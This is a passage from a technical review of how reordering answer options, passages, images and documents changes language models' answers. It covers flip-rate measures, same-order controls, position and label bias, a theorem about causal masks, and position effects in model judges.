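or the number of options times the error rate. With four options, a model that is right 98% of the time can flip on at most 8% of questions, and one that is right 90% of the time on at most 40%. At 75% accuracy or below, the limit is 100% or more and rules nothing out.

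A new model may therefore have a lower flip rate than an old one partly because it makes fewer mistakes. The limit also rises as the tester adds orders, because the same argument holds with the number of orders in place of K. Over all 24 orders, a model that is right 98% of the time could flip on up to 48% of questions.

The flip rate also depends on the questions. *Maya a1* points out that the rate can't be expected to reach zero on ambiguous questions, and so compares models only on identical sets of questions.

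A model's exam scores in two of the tested rotations can't differ by more than its flip rate, since only questions that flip can be right in one and wrong in the other. If the score moves by 10 points, at least 10% of questions must flip. But a small change in score doesn't mean that few questions flip. Zhu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and exam, and reordering never moved a score by more than 5.8 points, yet in every combination the chosen option changed on at least 40% of questions.

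### Separating order from chance

So far, every change in the answer has been counted as an effect of the order, but some changes are due to chance, and the chance of at least one such change rises with the number of calls. For the model in the last section, which gives tin a 70% probability in every order, that chance is 76% with four calls and 88% with six.

To allow for this, Paruchuri and colleagues use their six repeats of the original order as a same-order control. They calculate the flip rate over the six identical prompts and subtract it:

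order excess = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six repeats

One example uses questions about sets of medical images, with the images reordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% of questions across six orders and on 3% across six repeats with the order unchanged, an excess of 7 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 14% and 10%, an excess of 4 points. Flash changed its answers more often than Pro, but less of its instability seems to come from the order.

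The number of times the same prompt is sent has to match the number of orders tested, because more calls have more chances to disagree. Ok and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna questions from MMLU with the options in four rotations, then sent the original order once more. The model's choice changed on 34.2% of questions across the four rotations and on 16.8% between the two identical prompts. The 17.4-point difference overstates the effect of order because it compares four calls with two. When Ok and colleagues compared the original order with one other rotation at a time, the answers differed on 21.0% of questions, which is 4.2 points more than between the identical prompts.

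Even a well-matched subtraction only estimates the order effect. It can't identify which individual changes the order caused, and Paruchuri and colleagues note that the result can be negative. The estimate also can't be large when the answers are already very noisy. If a model changes its answer on 88% of questions by chance alone, the excess can't exceed 12 points, however strongly the order affects the model. In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests, the estimate for reordered answer options shrank at higher temperatures, from about 5 points to about 2 for both Gemini models, and they conclude that chance was masking the effect.

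The control is also weak because it repeats only the original order. If a model is surer of its answer in that order than in others, the control underestimates how much chance affects its answers in the other orders.

Open models run locally at temperature 0 can still give different answers in separate runs, though testers often assume that chance plays no part. Zhu and colleagues found that within a single run, each of 2,952 repeated prompts gave the same answer every time. When they repeated the whole test in a separate run, the most common answer over the ten orders changed on 2.3% of questions for one Qwen model, 3.7% for another, and none for an InternVL model. These figures are small compared with the models' flip rates, but they would matter in a test of a model that rarely flips.

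### Questions that mention position

Before the test begins, the tester has to remove any question whose right answer depends on the order of the items. For example, if a question asks what the second picture shows, moving the pictures changes the right answer. The tester will then count a flip against a model that reads the question properly and changes its answer, while a model that ignores the pictures and always gives the same answer will seem perfectly stable.

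Paruchuri and colleagues removed every image question that referred to an image's position in its wording or answer options. This eliminated 52 of the 70 questions they had drawn from the Mantis-Eval test, but only 5 of 200 from the MedFrameQA test. Without this screening, the flip rate on the Mantis-Eval questions would have been a poor measure of order effects.

Ordinary exams have the same problem with options such as "all of the above". Hanna and Feng found options of this sort in 78 of the 1,140 MMLU questions they sampled, or nearly 7%. Take a question that asks which metals melt below 350 °C, with these options:

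| Label | Original order | After one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | lead | zinc |
| B | tin | lead |
| C | both A and B | tin |
| D | zinc | both A and B |

In the original order, "both A and B" means lead and tin, which is correct. After one rotation, it means zinc and lead, which is wrong because zinc melts at about 420 °C. The tester's software would still mark "both A and B" as the right answer and penalise a model for rejecting it. Rewriting the option as "both lead and tin" would let the tester keep the question.

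## How often do current models change their answer with the order?

In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions, presenting the options in six orders. The most consistent commercial models changed their choice on roughly one question in ten, and the smallest open model did so on eight in ten. The team concluded that none of the models was order-invariant. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described models that reason at length as "nearly immune to position bias". Both conclusions can be right, because Paruchuri's team counted individual answers that changed, while Li's team compared average accuracy.

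### Eighteen models and five kinds of reordering

Paruchuri and colleagues tested six commercial models, all of which reasoned before answering, and 12 open models that they ran themselves. They reordered answer options, passages of evidence, documents ranked by a search system, sets of images, and mixed sequences of text and pictures. These are the flip rates over six orders for nine of the models, with the average for all 18:

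| Model (May 2026) | Answer options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and pictures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 30% | 26% |
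| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 40% | 27% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 44% | 46% | 19% | 33% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer least often overall, with a mean flip rate of 13.4%. Its mean would be about 10.5% without the mixed sequences, whose results are the least certain of the five columns. Replies to the mixed sequences were free-form, so a model was used to check whether six differently worded answers meant the same thing. On questions with short known answers, this method gave flip rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than comparing the replies directly with the known answer.

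The figures for answer options come from about 400 questions per model, half from CommonsenseQA and half from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. With samples of that size, each of the top three figures (9%, 11% and 13%) could be off by about 3 points, so they are too close to rank.

Some flips happen by chance. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this on MMLU-Pro by sending the two Gemini models the same order six times. After they subtracted the changes that occurred, between 51% and 75% of the models' flip rate remained. They did not run this control on Claude or ChatGPT, but they did send each order three times to all six commercial models and take the majority answer, which moved the flip rates by no more than 4 points. In that check, three identical calls disagreed in 28.7% of cases for ChatGPT 5.5 and 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, so ChatGPT 5.5's 9% does not measure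 the effect of order alone.

How often a model changes its answer with the order depends as much on the task as on the model. In smaller runs of 50 or 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 6% of commonsense questions, 10% of MMLU-Pro questions and 29% of maths questions with pictures. The two Gemini models also had to pick a software tool from a list of descriptions. Neither changed its choice in 200 cases where the request clearly pointed to one tool, but on a harder set they changed it on 52% and 55% of requests.

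A user can't rely on a model's stated confidence as a warning. On medical questions with reordered passages, seven models all flipped more often than their confidence implied. The excess was 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. (A model that says it is 90% sure but flips on 30% of questions has an excess of 20.)

More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between ability and flip rate across the 18 models. Part of this is automatic, since an accurate model has few wrong answers to switch to. But Ok and colleagues found correlations between −0.89 and −0.98 even when they measured accuracy on questions, exams or orders that they hadn't used to calculate the flip rate. Larger models also flipped less, up to a point. When answer options were reordered, the flip rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-VL models fell from 79% to 27% as they grew from 0.8 to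 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Accuracy with the correct answer at A, B, C or D

Li and colleagues took about 14,000 MMLU questions and moved every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D. They used eight models with extended reasoning switched off and four styles of prompt. In the "step by step" styles, the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. The accuracy gaps by position, in points, were:

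| Model (October 2026) | Direct answer | Direct, with five worked examples | Step by step | Step by step, with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
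| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The paper concludes that larger models are less biased. The evidence in the table comes mainly from the smallest model, whose gaps average 20.7 points. The other seven models' averages range from 3.8 to 8.2 points and don't fall steadily as size increases. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly.

The prompt had a clearer effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap for six of the eight models. Worked examples sometimes widened it, and DeepSeek V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can add their own bias, for instance if some letters are the correct answer more often than others.

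They also tried the step-by-step prompt in four other languages, with 1,425 questions in each:

| Model (October 2026) | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
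| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is larger than that of the smallest Qwen model, although its gaps in the other languages are modest. Qwen3-32B is almost even in Chinese but has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. A small gap in English is evidently a poor guide to the gap in other languages. Gaps of a point or two may be due to chance, because the gap is the highest of four scores minus the lowest and so can never be negative.

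The "nearly immune" conclusion rests on two models from one company, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4, with extended reasoning on. V3.2 became more even across positions. V4 was already nearly even, and its accuracy fell slightly. The test did not include GPT-5.2 or the Qwen models, so it can't show whether extended reasoning would close GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also placed one useful document among 20 and varied its position. The gaps between positions averaged about 4 points, and most models did worst with the document in the middle. On multiple-choice questions, the models generally did best when the correct option came first.

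### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A model's accuracy can be equal at every position even when many of its individual choices change with the order. In August 2026, Hanna and Feng reported both measurements for Claude Haiku 4.5 answering MMLU questions directly. The model changed its choice on 22.5% of questions over four rotations, but its accuracy at the four positions had a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, so the best and worst positions were about one point apart.

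Reasoning can also even out a model's accuracy without preventing flips. It did this for Llama-3.1-8B in Hanna and Feng's tests, where the flip rate stayed above 50%. The commercial models in the May 2026 tests all used reasoning, but still flipped on 9% to 23% of questions when the options moved. Raising the Gemini models' reasoning limit from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens barely changed their flip rates on MMLU-Pro, which stayed between 8% and 12%.

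The two studies also used different questions. One used MMLU, which has four options per question and many questions that are easy for current models, and tested four orders. Paruchuri and colleagues used harder questions with more options, and tested six orders. They counted a question as flipped if even one of the six answers differed, so their count includes changes due to chance, which largely cancel out in an exam score. No model appears in both studies, so we don't know how often DeepSeek's reasoning models changed individual answers while their average scores stayed level.

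### Models from the second half of 2026

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of six newer language models: GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. All six ran at low reasoning effort and answered 1,700 questions from graduate-level and law exams, each in eight orders.

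No model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points over the eight orders. This doesn't rule out a position bias, because the orders were mostly random and spread the correct answers over all positions. Individual choices varied much more than accuracy. When the list was reversed, GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 170 questions, or 10%. It went from right to wrong on 56, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52, so its score rose by six questions.

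Song and colleagues also sent each question eight times in its original order. GPT-6.1-sol gave at least two different answers on 18% of questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 17% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 58%. Using eight different orders instead raised the six models' flip rates by only 2.1 to 7.2 points. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's rate rose from 46.3% to 51.1%.

Most of the instability in these models therefore appears even when the order stays the same. But large random variation can hide an order effect, which makes the small increase for GLM-5.3-Flash hard to interpret. Higher reasoning effort might give different results.

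Decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text, show the opposite pattern. Song and colleagues tested two versions of Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe, and 12 models that imitate it. When sent the same request eight times, the imitations gave the same answer every time on at least 91.9% of questions. Reordering raised their flip rates by 36 to 69 percentage points, and Jev's by about 26. Testing only with repeated prompts would have made these models look very reliable.

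*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (September 2026) found that the kind of option also matters for decision models. Two random orders led to the same choice on 58% to 78% of questions whose options form a scale, such as a rating, but on at least 95.6% of questions whose options are separate categories. Average accuracy changed by less than one point for both kinds of question.

### Easy questions and hard ones

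Low flip rates often come from tests that are easy for the model. In April 2026, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reported that leading models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers on the US law-school admission test when the options were shuffled. One of them, GPT-5, got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right before the shuffle and 98.7% after, so few of its answers could have changed. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers. The paper attributes these changes to chance because gains and losses were about equal. But GPT-6.1-sol's gains and losses were also nearly equal when its list was reversed, and equal totals don't show whether chance or order caused the changes.

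Song and colleagues separately analyzed the 487 questions that all six models they compared had answered correctly in the original order. GPT-6.1-sol stayed right in all eight orders on 98.4% of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 97.7%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 96.1% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 92.6%. The other two models had lower rates, including 69.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over the full set of questions, GPT-6.1-sol kept about 89% of its initially correct answers.

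Models may not show a clear bias on very hard questions either. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a July 2026 study by Tamba, who tested four commercial models on every order of the options. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's usual accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes for a bias to show.

Models differ in how much they rely on an option's position when they have to guess. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (August 2026) hid the text of 400 legal questions, showed models only the options, and moved the correct one through all four positions. Accuracy varied with position by 53 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 8.5 points for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 answered about half the questions correctly wherever the correct option was placed, because it could often recognise the answer from the wording of the options.

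### Lists of hundreds of options

Exams rarely offer more than ten options, but a company may ask a model to choose among hundreds of products, diagnoses or software tools. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, a September study, lengthened the list while keeping one correct option in it. In a test of medical diagnosis, accuracy fell as follows:

| Number of options | GPT-5.4's accuracy (September 2026) |
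|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% |
| 160 | 77.5% |
| 320 | 68.0% |
| 640 | 49.0% |

Small open models did far worse. With 640 options, Qwen3-30B answered correctly about 9% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B about 2%, and Phi-4-mini almost never. The longer prompt was not the main reason, since adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to a short list lowered the three models' scores by at most 8.5 points, and in some cases not at all.

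A longer list contains more tempting wrong answers, so this fall in accuracy is not itself an order effect. But the open models increasingly chose options near the top as the list grew. With 160 possible diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The pattern remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, so the models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers.

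To see how this affects accuracy, they kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the correct one at different points. The later it came, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it, and this effect grew with the length of the list. The model was also more likely to stay with the wrong option it had preferred before the insertion.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues found that the share of questions decision models got right in every order fell far below their average accuracy when there were many options. When OpenAI's Decisions API, one of these models, sorted customer requests into four categories, that share was only 2.2% below its average accuracy. With 151 categories, it was 55.8% below. Some of the increase comes from the method, because they tested each question in as many orders as it had options, so questions with more categories had more chances to go wrong.

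*Consider, Then Choose* (2026), an October study of small open models, avoids this problem by always comparing two orders. The flip rate still grew with the number of options. Even with a method that averages over rotations of the list, the rate rose from under 1% with two options to 10–11% with 20. Over the same range, the share of questions on which the model was uncertain rose from 7% to 24%.

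Errors also accumulate when one choice leads to another. For website tasks that take at least five steps, Liu and colleagues divided how often a model succeeded in every order by how often it succeeded on average. For the most consistent of ten decision models, this ratio fell from 88.8% at the first step to 53.8% by the fifth.

### Does the order change which model ranks higher?

When two models have similar scores, the order of the options can change which one ranks higher. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared small open models on three exams with questions about videos, using ten orders of the options. On two of the exams, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL swapped places under one of the ten orders.

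Larger differences between models' scores remain despite order effects. In the May 2026 tests, the six commercial models had the same ranking on the full set of questions as on the questions where all six orders gave the same answer. Reordering an exam normally leaves the correct answers scattered over the positions, so a position bias helps on some questions and hurts on others. The score moves by a few points at most, even with a model like InternVL2.5 or Qwen3-VL. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 39.2% of the answers that were right in one order were wrong in at least one other.

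That protection fails when the correct answers cluster at one letter. *ToolGate* (September 2026) describes a scientific benchmark that a model helped write. The proposed answer was C on 43.9% of the questions that passed an initial check. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to filter out easy questions, chose C in 66% of its calls. It was right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% otherwise.

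After the researchers shuffled the options and graded GPT-5.4 on the value it chose rather than the letter, its accuracy was between 28% and 33% at every position. In a pilot, 191 of the 260 questions that had looked easy no longer counted as easy.

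## Why does the order affect the answer?

Order effects are possible because a language model reads a list as a sequence. That alone doesn't explain why one model favours A and another the last option, or why many answers stay the same in every order. Researchers have looked for other causes in the option letters, the closeness of the decision, and the reasoning a model writes before answering. Several of these may affect the same model.

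### How a model reads a list

Most language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a long row of numbers, called its representation, and update that row layer by layer. Position encodings give the network information about where each token is. A causal mask keeps each token from drawing on later ones. In the list "lead, tin, zinc, aluminium", the model computes its representation of lead without any information about the other metals, while its representation of aluminium can draw on all three. If the list is reversed, the representation of lead can draw on the other three metals, and that of aluminium can draw on none.

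Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how much the causal mask matters by moving a passage of text. They gave 21 open models reading-comprehension questions with four options. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the options and 54.5% when it came after, about the same as with no passage. When the passage comes last, the mask keeps it out of the options' representations. BERT and two similar models, which have no causal mask, did equally well in either order.

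Those models also differ from the others in size and training, so Ok and Lee's internal changes to the masked models are better evidence. When they put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When they put the passage last but copied in the options' representations from the passage-first order, accuracy rose by 6 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.

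These experiments show that the mask can cause an order effect. But Ok and Lee moved the passage relative to the options and did not measure how much the mask contributes when only the options are reordered.

### A theorem about restoring the order

A model could avoid order effects by first sorting every list into a standard order, such as alphabetical. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot do this within the space the input takes up.

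Let Y be a list in its standard order, P a reordering, and Y_P = PY the list as it appears in the prompt. The network receives both P and Y_P, and has to recover

Y = P⁻¹Y_P

The theorem applies to every reordering P that moves at least one item. For any number of layers and any weights, there is some list Y that the network does not restore in any block of its residual stream, the representations passed from layer to layer.

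The proof depends on the causal mask, which prevents each position from using later ones. Suppose the prompt lists "zinc, lead, tin, aluminium" and the standard order is alphabetical. Aluminium has to move from last place to first, but the representation in first place would be the same if the last metal were copper. The network can't write the sorted list after the original either, because the input ends with the last metal.

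Alur and colleagues prove that either of two changes lifts the limit and makes two layers enough. One is to remove the mask. The other is to keep the mask but add one blank "scratch" token per item after the list, which gives the network room to write the sorted list after reading all of it. In a small experiment with lists of ten items, a network with the mask did no better than random guessing, while the same network without it was almost perfect.

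The simplified network has attention layers but not the feed-forward blocks that real transformers place between them. Those blocks work on one position at a time, so adding them would not carry information backwards. The task is easier than a real one because the network is given the exact reordering of the list.

Even so, the theorem doesn't imply that a real model's answer must depend on the order. Sorting the options into a standard order is one way to guarantee a stable answer, but a model could also choose the same option without sorting them. It chooses at a token after the list, where it can draw on every option. Ordinary prompts also continue past the list, even if only with the word "Answer:", and a model that reasons first adds many more tokens.

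Alur and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens may help partly by serving as scratch space, regardless of their content. However, their proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce those weights. Reasoning did not make the commercial models tested in May 2026 order-invariant.

### Letters against positions

Knowing a model's architecture also isn't enough to predict which options it will favour. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA models of different sizes favoured different letters, although the models had the same design and training data. To find out whether such a preference comes from the letter or its position, the researchers ran two tests that broke the usual pairing of letter and position.

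In the first, they shuffled the letters, so that the options might carry the labels B, D, A and C from top to bottom. Each letter then appears in every position, and any remaining imbalance between letters must be label bias. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its choice, which leaves only position bias. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

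| Labels | RStd on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | RStd on ARC | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

The imbalance persisted when the letters were moved to different options but nearly disappeared when they were removed, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause. Position bias was less consistent across models. Without letters, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still clearly favored some positions, and the imbalance in two Llama 2 models grew slightly on both exams.

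Removing the letters also makes the model answer with a whole option instead of one letter, and part of the improvement may come from this change in format. RStd is also a poor measure of how many individual answers would change.

Label bias was less prominent in later tests. Wei and colleagues varied the option letters and the option order separately for Llama 2 7B. On abstract algebra questions, changing only the letters altered 59% of the model's answers, and changing only the order altered 26%. On electrical engineering questions, the figures were 52% and 78%.

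For at least one newer model, position seems to matter more than the label. In August 2026, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it could not see the question, chose the first of four options 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. If the model were avoiding only the letter A, it should have chosen the first option more often when that letter was replaced. But the first Cyrillic letter and the digit 1 also begin their series, so the model could still be avoiding whichever label normally comes first. Shuffling the labels, as Zheng and colleagues did, would show whether it is avoiding the first position or the first label.

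### Where the lean comes from

Training can bias a model toward certain options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen and Llama models received further training on questions with either two options or ten. They were then tested on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. The models trained on two options chose A and B too often, those trained on ten chose almost evenly, and the original models fell in between. Because the letters were in order, the bias could equally be toward the top of the list rather than toward the letters A and B.

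The prompt can also bias a model toward one letter. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 questions and their options out of random words and picked each "correct" answer at random, so a model should score about 25%. They put five worked examples before each question, with the correct answers to the examples and the question all at the same letter. Some models then scored above 95%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS referred directly to the examples' answers in its written reasoning, while other models followed the pattern without mentioning it.

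When Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models' accuracy fell to close to 25%. On real exams, the same change cut the variance in accuracy between orders to about a third. Because the change both removes the letters and alters the form of the answer, the results don't show which matters more.

Studies of models' internals suggest how both the letter and the position of an option could influence the answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of examining those internals, uses the hypothesis that a model first finds the answer's position and then looks up the letter there. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that read mainly from the text of the options when the model chooses. It contrasts them with heads found in earlier work, which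 read the letters and pass the chosen one to the output. If models work in these two stages, position bias could enter at the first and label bias at the second, though this is still a conjecture.

More direct evidence on position comes from models that write questions instead of answering them. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten models to write four-option questions and counted where they put the correct answer. Llama models favoured A on general-knowledge questions, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B. The models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters, so the letters seem to have reduced a position bias in this task.

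Tang and colleagues also found that before a model had written any options, its representations of the question predicted the correct answer's position better than chance. They then altered those representations in Llama-3.2-3B, using 200 questions for which it had put the correct answer at A. At the most effective setting, the answer moved to B in just over 22% of cases. This shows that internal representations can influence where a model puts the correct answer when it writes a question, but finding the correct answer to an existing question may work differently.

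### Close decisions

A fixed lean towards one letter changes only those answers that were already close. Suppose a model gives tin a score of 2.0 and the other metals less, and the letter A adds 0.5 to whichever metal carries it:

| | Lead's score without the bonus | Lead's score at A | Model's choice with lead at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close decision | 1.8 | 2.3 | lead |
| Clear decision | 1.0 | 1.5 | tin |

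The bonus is the same in both rows, but it changes the answer only when lead and tin are nearly tied. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed in 2023 that order effects come from this combination of uncertainty and positional preference.

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues reported results that fit this account. Across 41 open models and 12 exams, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. High accuracy limits how high the flip rate can be, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option exams where models scored 75% or less.

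Flips were also more common when the model's decision was close. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable options in the original order. In a typical test, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen question that didn't about 85% of the time. Low accuracy alone can't explain this, because the figure was still 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

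Positional skew, or how unevenly the changing answers were spread across positions, had a much weaker link with accuracy (−0.33). Ok and colleagues used 5% of the questions to estimate each model's label prior, its average preference for each letter. On the remaining questions, the changing answers leaned towards the letters that the prior favoured. The typical similarity between the skew and the prior was 0.87 on four-option exams, where 1 is a perfect match, and −0.10 after the researchers scrambled the prior's letters.

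Dividing each letter's probability by this prior, a correction called PriDe, reduced the skew by about 36% on average but the flip rate by only about 2%. If a fixed bonus for each letter were the only cause, removing it exactly would make the answers agree in every order. A fixed preference therefore seems to explain much of which letters the changing answers move to, but little of how many answers change. The remaining flips may come from preferences that vary by question or from an imprecise estimate of the prior. Ok and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

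The correlations don't show that uncertainty causes flips. Better training could make a model both more accurate and less sensitive to order without either change producing the other. The gap between the top two options comes from the same output scores that decide the answer. When the gap is small, a small shift in those scores would change the answer, but the gap doesn't show what causes the shift.

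The link between the skew and the label prior has a similar weakness. Ok and colleagues did intervene, but only on the output probabilities, after the model had finished its computation. Their result shows where the skew can be removed, but not where it began. Their "label prior" may also partly reflect position, because A always came first in their lists. Testing whether uncertainty causes the skew would require changing the uncertainty inside the model without changing the question or the model's knowledge, which Ok and colleagues leave to future work.

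### Reasoning that justifies the answer

Written reasoning could correct a model's initial preference for the option the order favoured, or it could justify that preference. Paruchuri and colleagues looked for signs of such justification by having Gemini Pro sort answers that changed with the order into six types of failure. One type was "positional anchoring", in which the answer follows a position. Gemini Pro put 58% of 126 cases in another type, "content rationalization", in which the model justifies each of its different answers from the content of the options or evidence. The cases came from MMLU-Pro, maths questions with pictures, and medical questions with reordered passages.

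ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then classified the same cases and 99 others. Across all three judges, 59% of the labels were rationalization or hallucination, 18% were positional anchoring and 24% were something else. The judges often disagreed, with agreement of 0.28 for six categories and 0.30 for three, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On 49 image questions from Mantis-Eval, Claude labeled 98% of the answer changes as rationalization and ChatGPT labeled 55%. Most Mantis-Eval questions mention an image's position, so some of the changes may have been correct.

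The judges also saw only the orders, the answers and short excerpts of the replies, often without the question. Paruchuri and colleagues call the labels "diagnostic, not causal". Even a judge with the full text would struggle to tell whether the order had determined the choice before the reasoning began, because an argument for lead can read the same in both cases.

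## What happens when a model judges or ranks a list?

A model asked to judge essays, products or search results usually does so in one of three ways. It compares two items and names the better one, reads a whole list and picks the best item or ranks them all, or scores a single item on a scale that the prompt describes. Order may affect scoring too, even though there is only one item to judge, because a scale from 1 to 5 is itself a list of five options that the prompt has to give in some order.

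### Comparing two items

With two items, a tester can swap them and see whether the same one wins. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported this test for early model judges, most of which favoured the first reply. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines position consistency as the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, which is one minus the flip rate. It also defines preference fairness, which shows whether the inconsistent pairs favour the first or second item. The score runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first item to 1 for a judge that always picks the second.

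Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie:

| What the judge picks | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same item in both orders | 60 |
| Whichever item is first | 30 |
| Whichever item is second | 10 |

Position consistency is 60/100, or 0.60. For preference fairness, Shi and colleagues multiply each of the other two counts by its share of the 40 inconsistent pairs, then subtract:

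10 × 10/40 − 30 × 30/40 = 2.5 − 22.5 = −20

With 100 pairs, the result can range from −100 to 100, so the score is −0.20, a lean towards the first item. Without ties, the formula always reduces to a simple difference, here (10 − 30)/100.

If the 40 inconsistent pairs split 20–20, preference fairness would be 0, although swapping the items would still change the winner in 40% of pairs.

Shi and colleagues tested 15 older models as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of pairs, with almost no lean towards either position. On software-development tasks, GPT-4 leaned towards the first item (−0.13) and Claude towards the second (0.22). A tester therefore can't measure a judge's lean on one task and assume it applies to another.

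Judges were least consistent when the two replies were similar in quality. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied the difficulty of the choice. They gave five models Italian questions with one right and one wrong answer, both with and without a passage containing the right answer. In a third version, both answers were irrelevant to the question. Position bias was almost absent with the passage and grew sharply as the choice became less certain, which fits the last section's account of close decisions.

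For newer judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50%. In the example of 100 pairs, the first item wins 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, so the distance is 10 points. These are some of their results on MT-Bench:

| Judge (tested March–April 2026) | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
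| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
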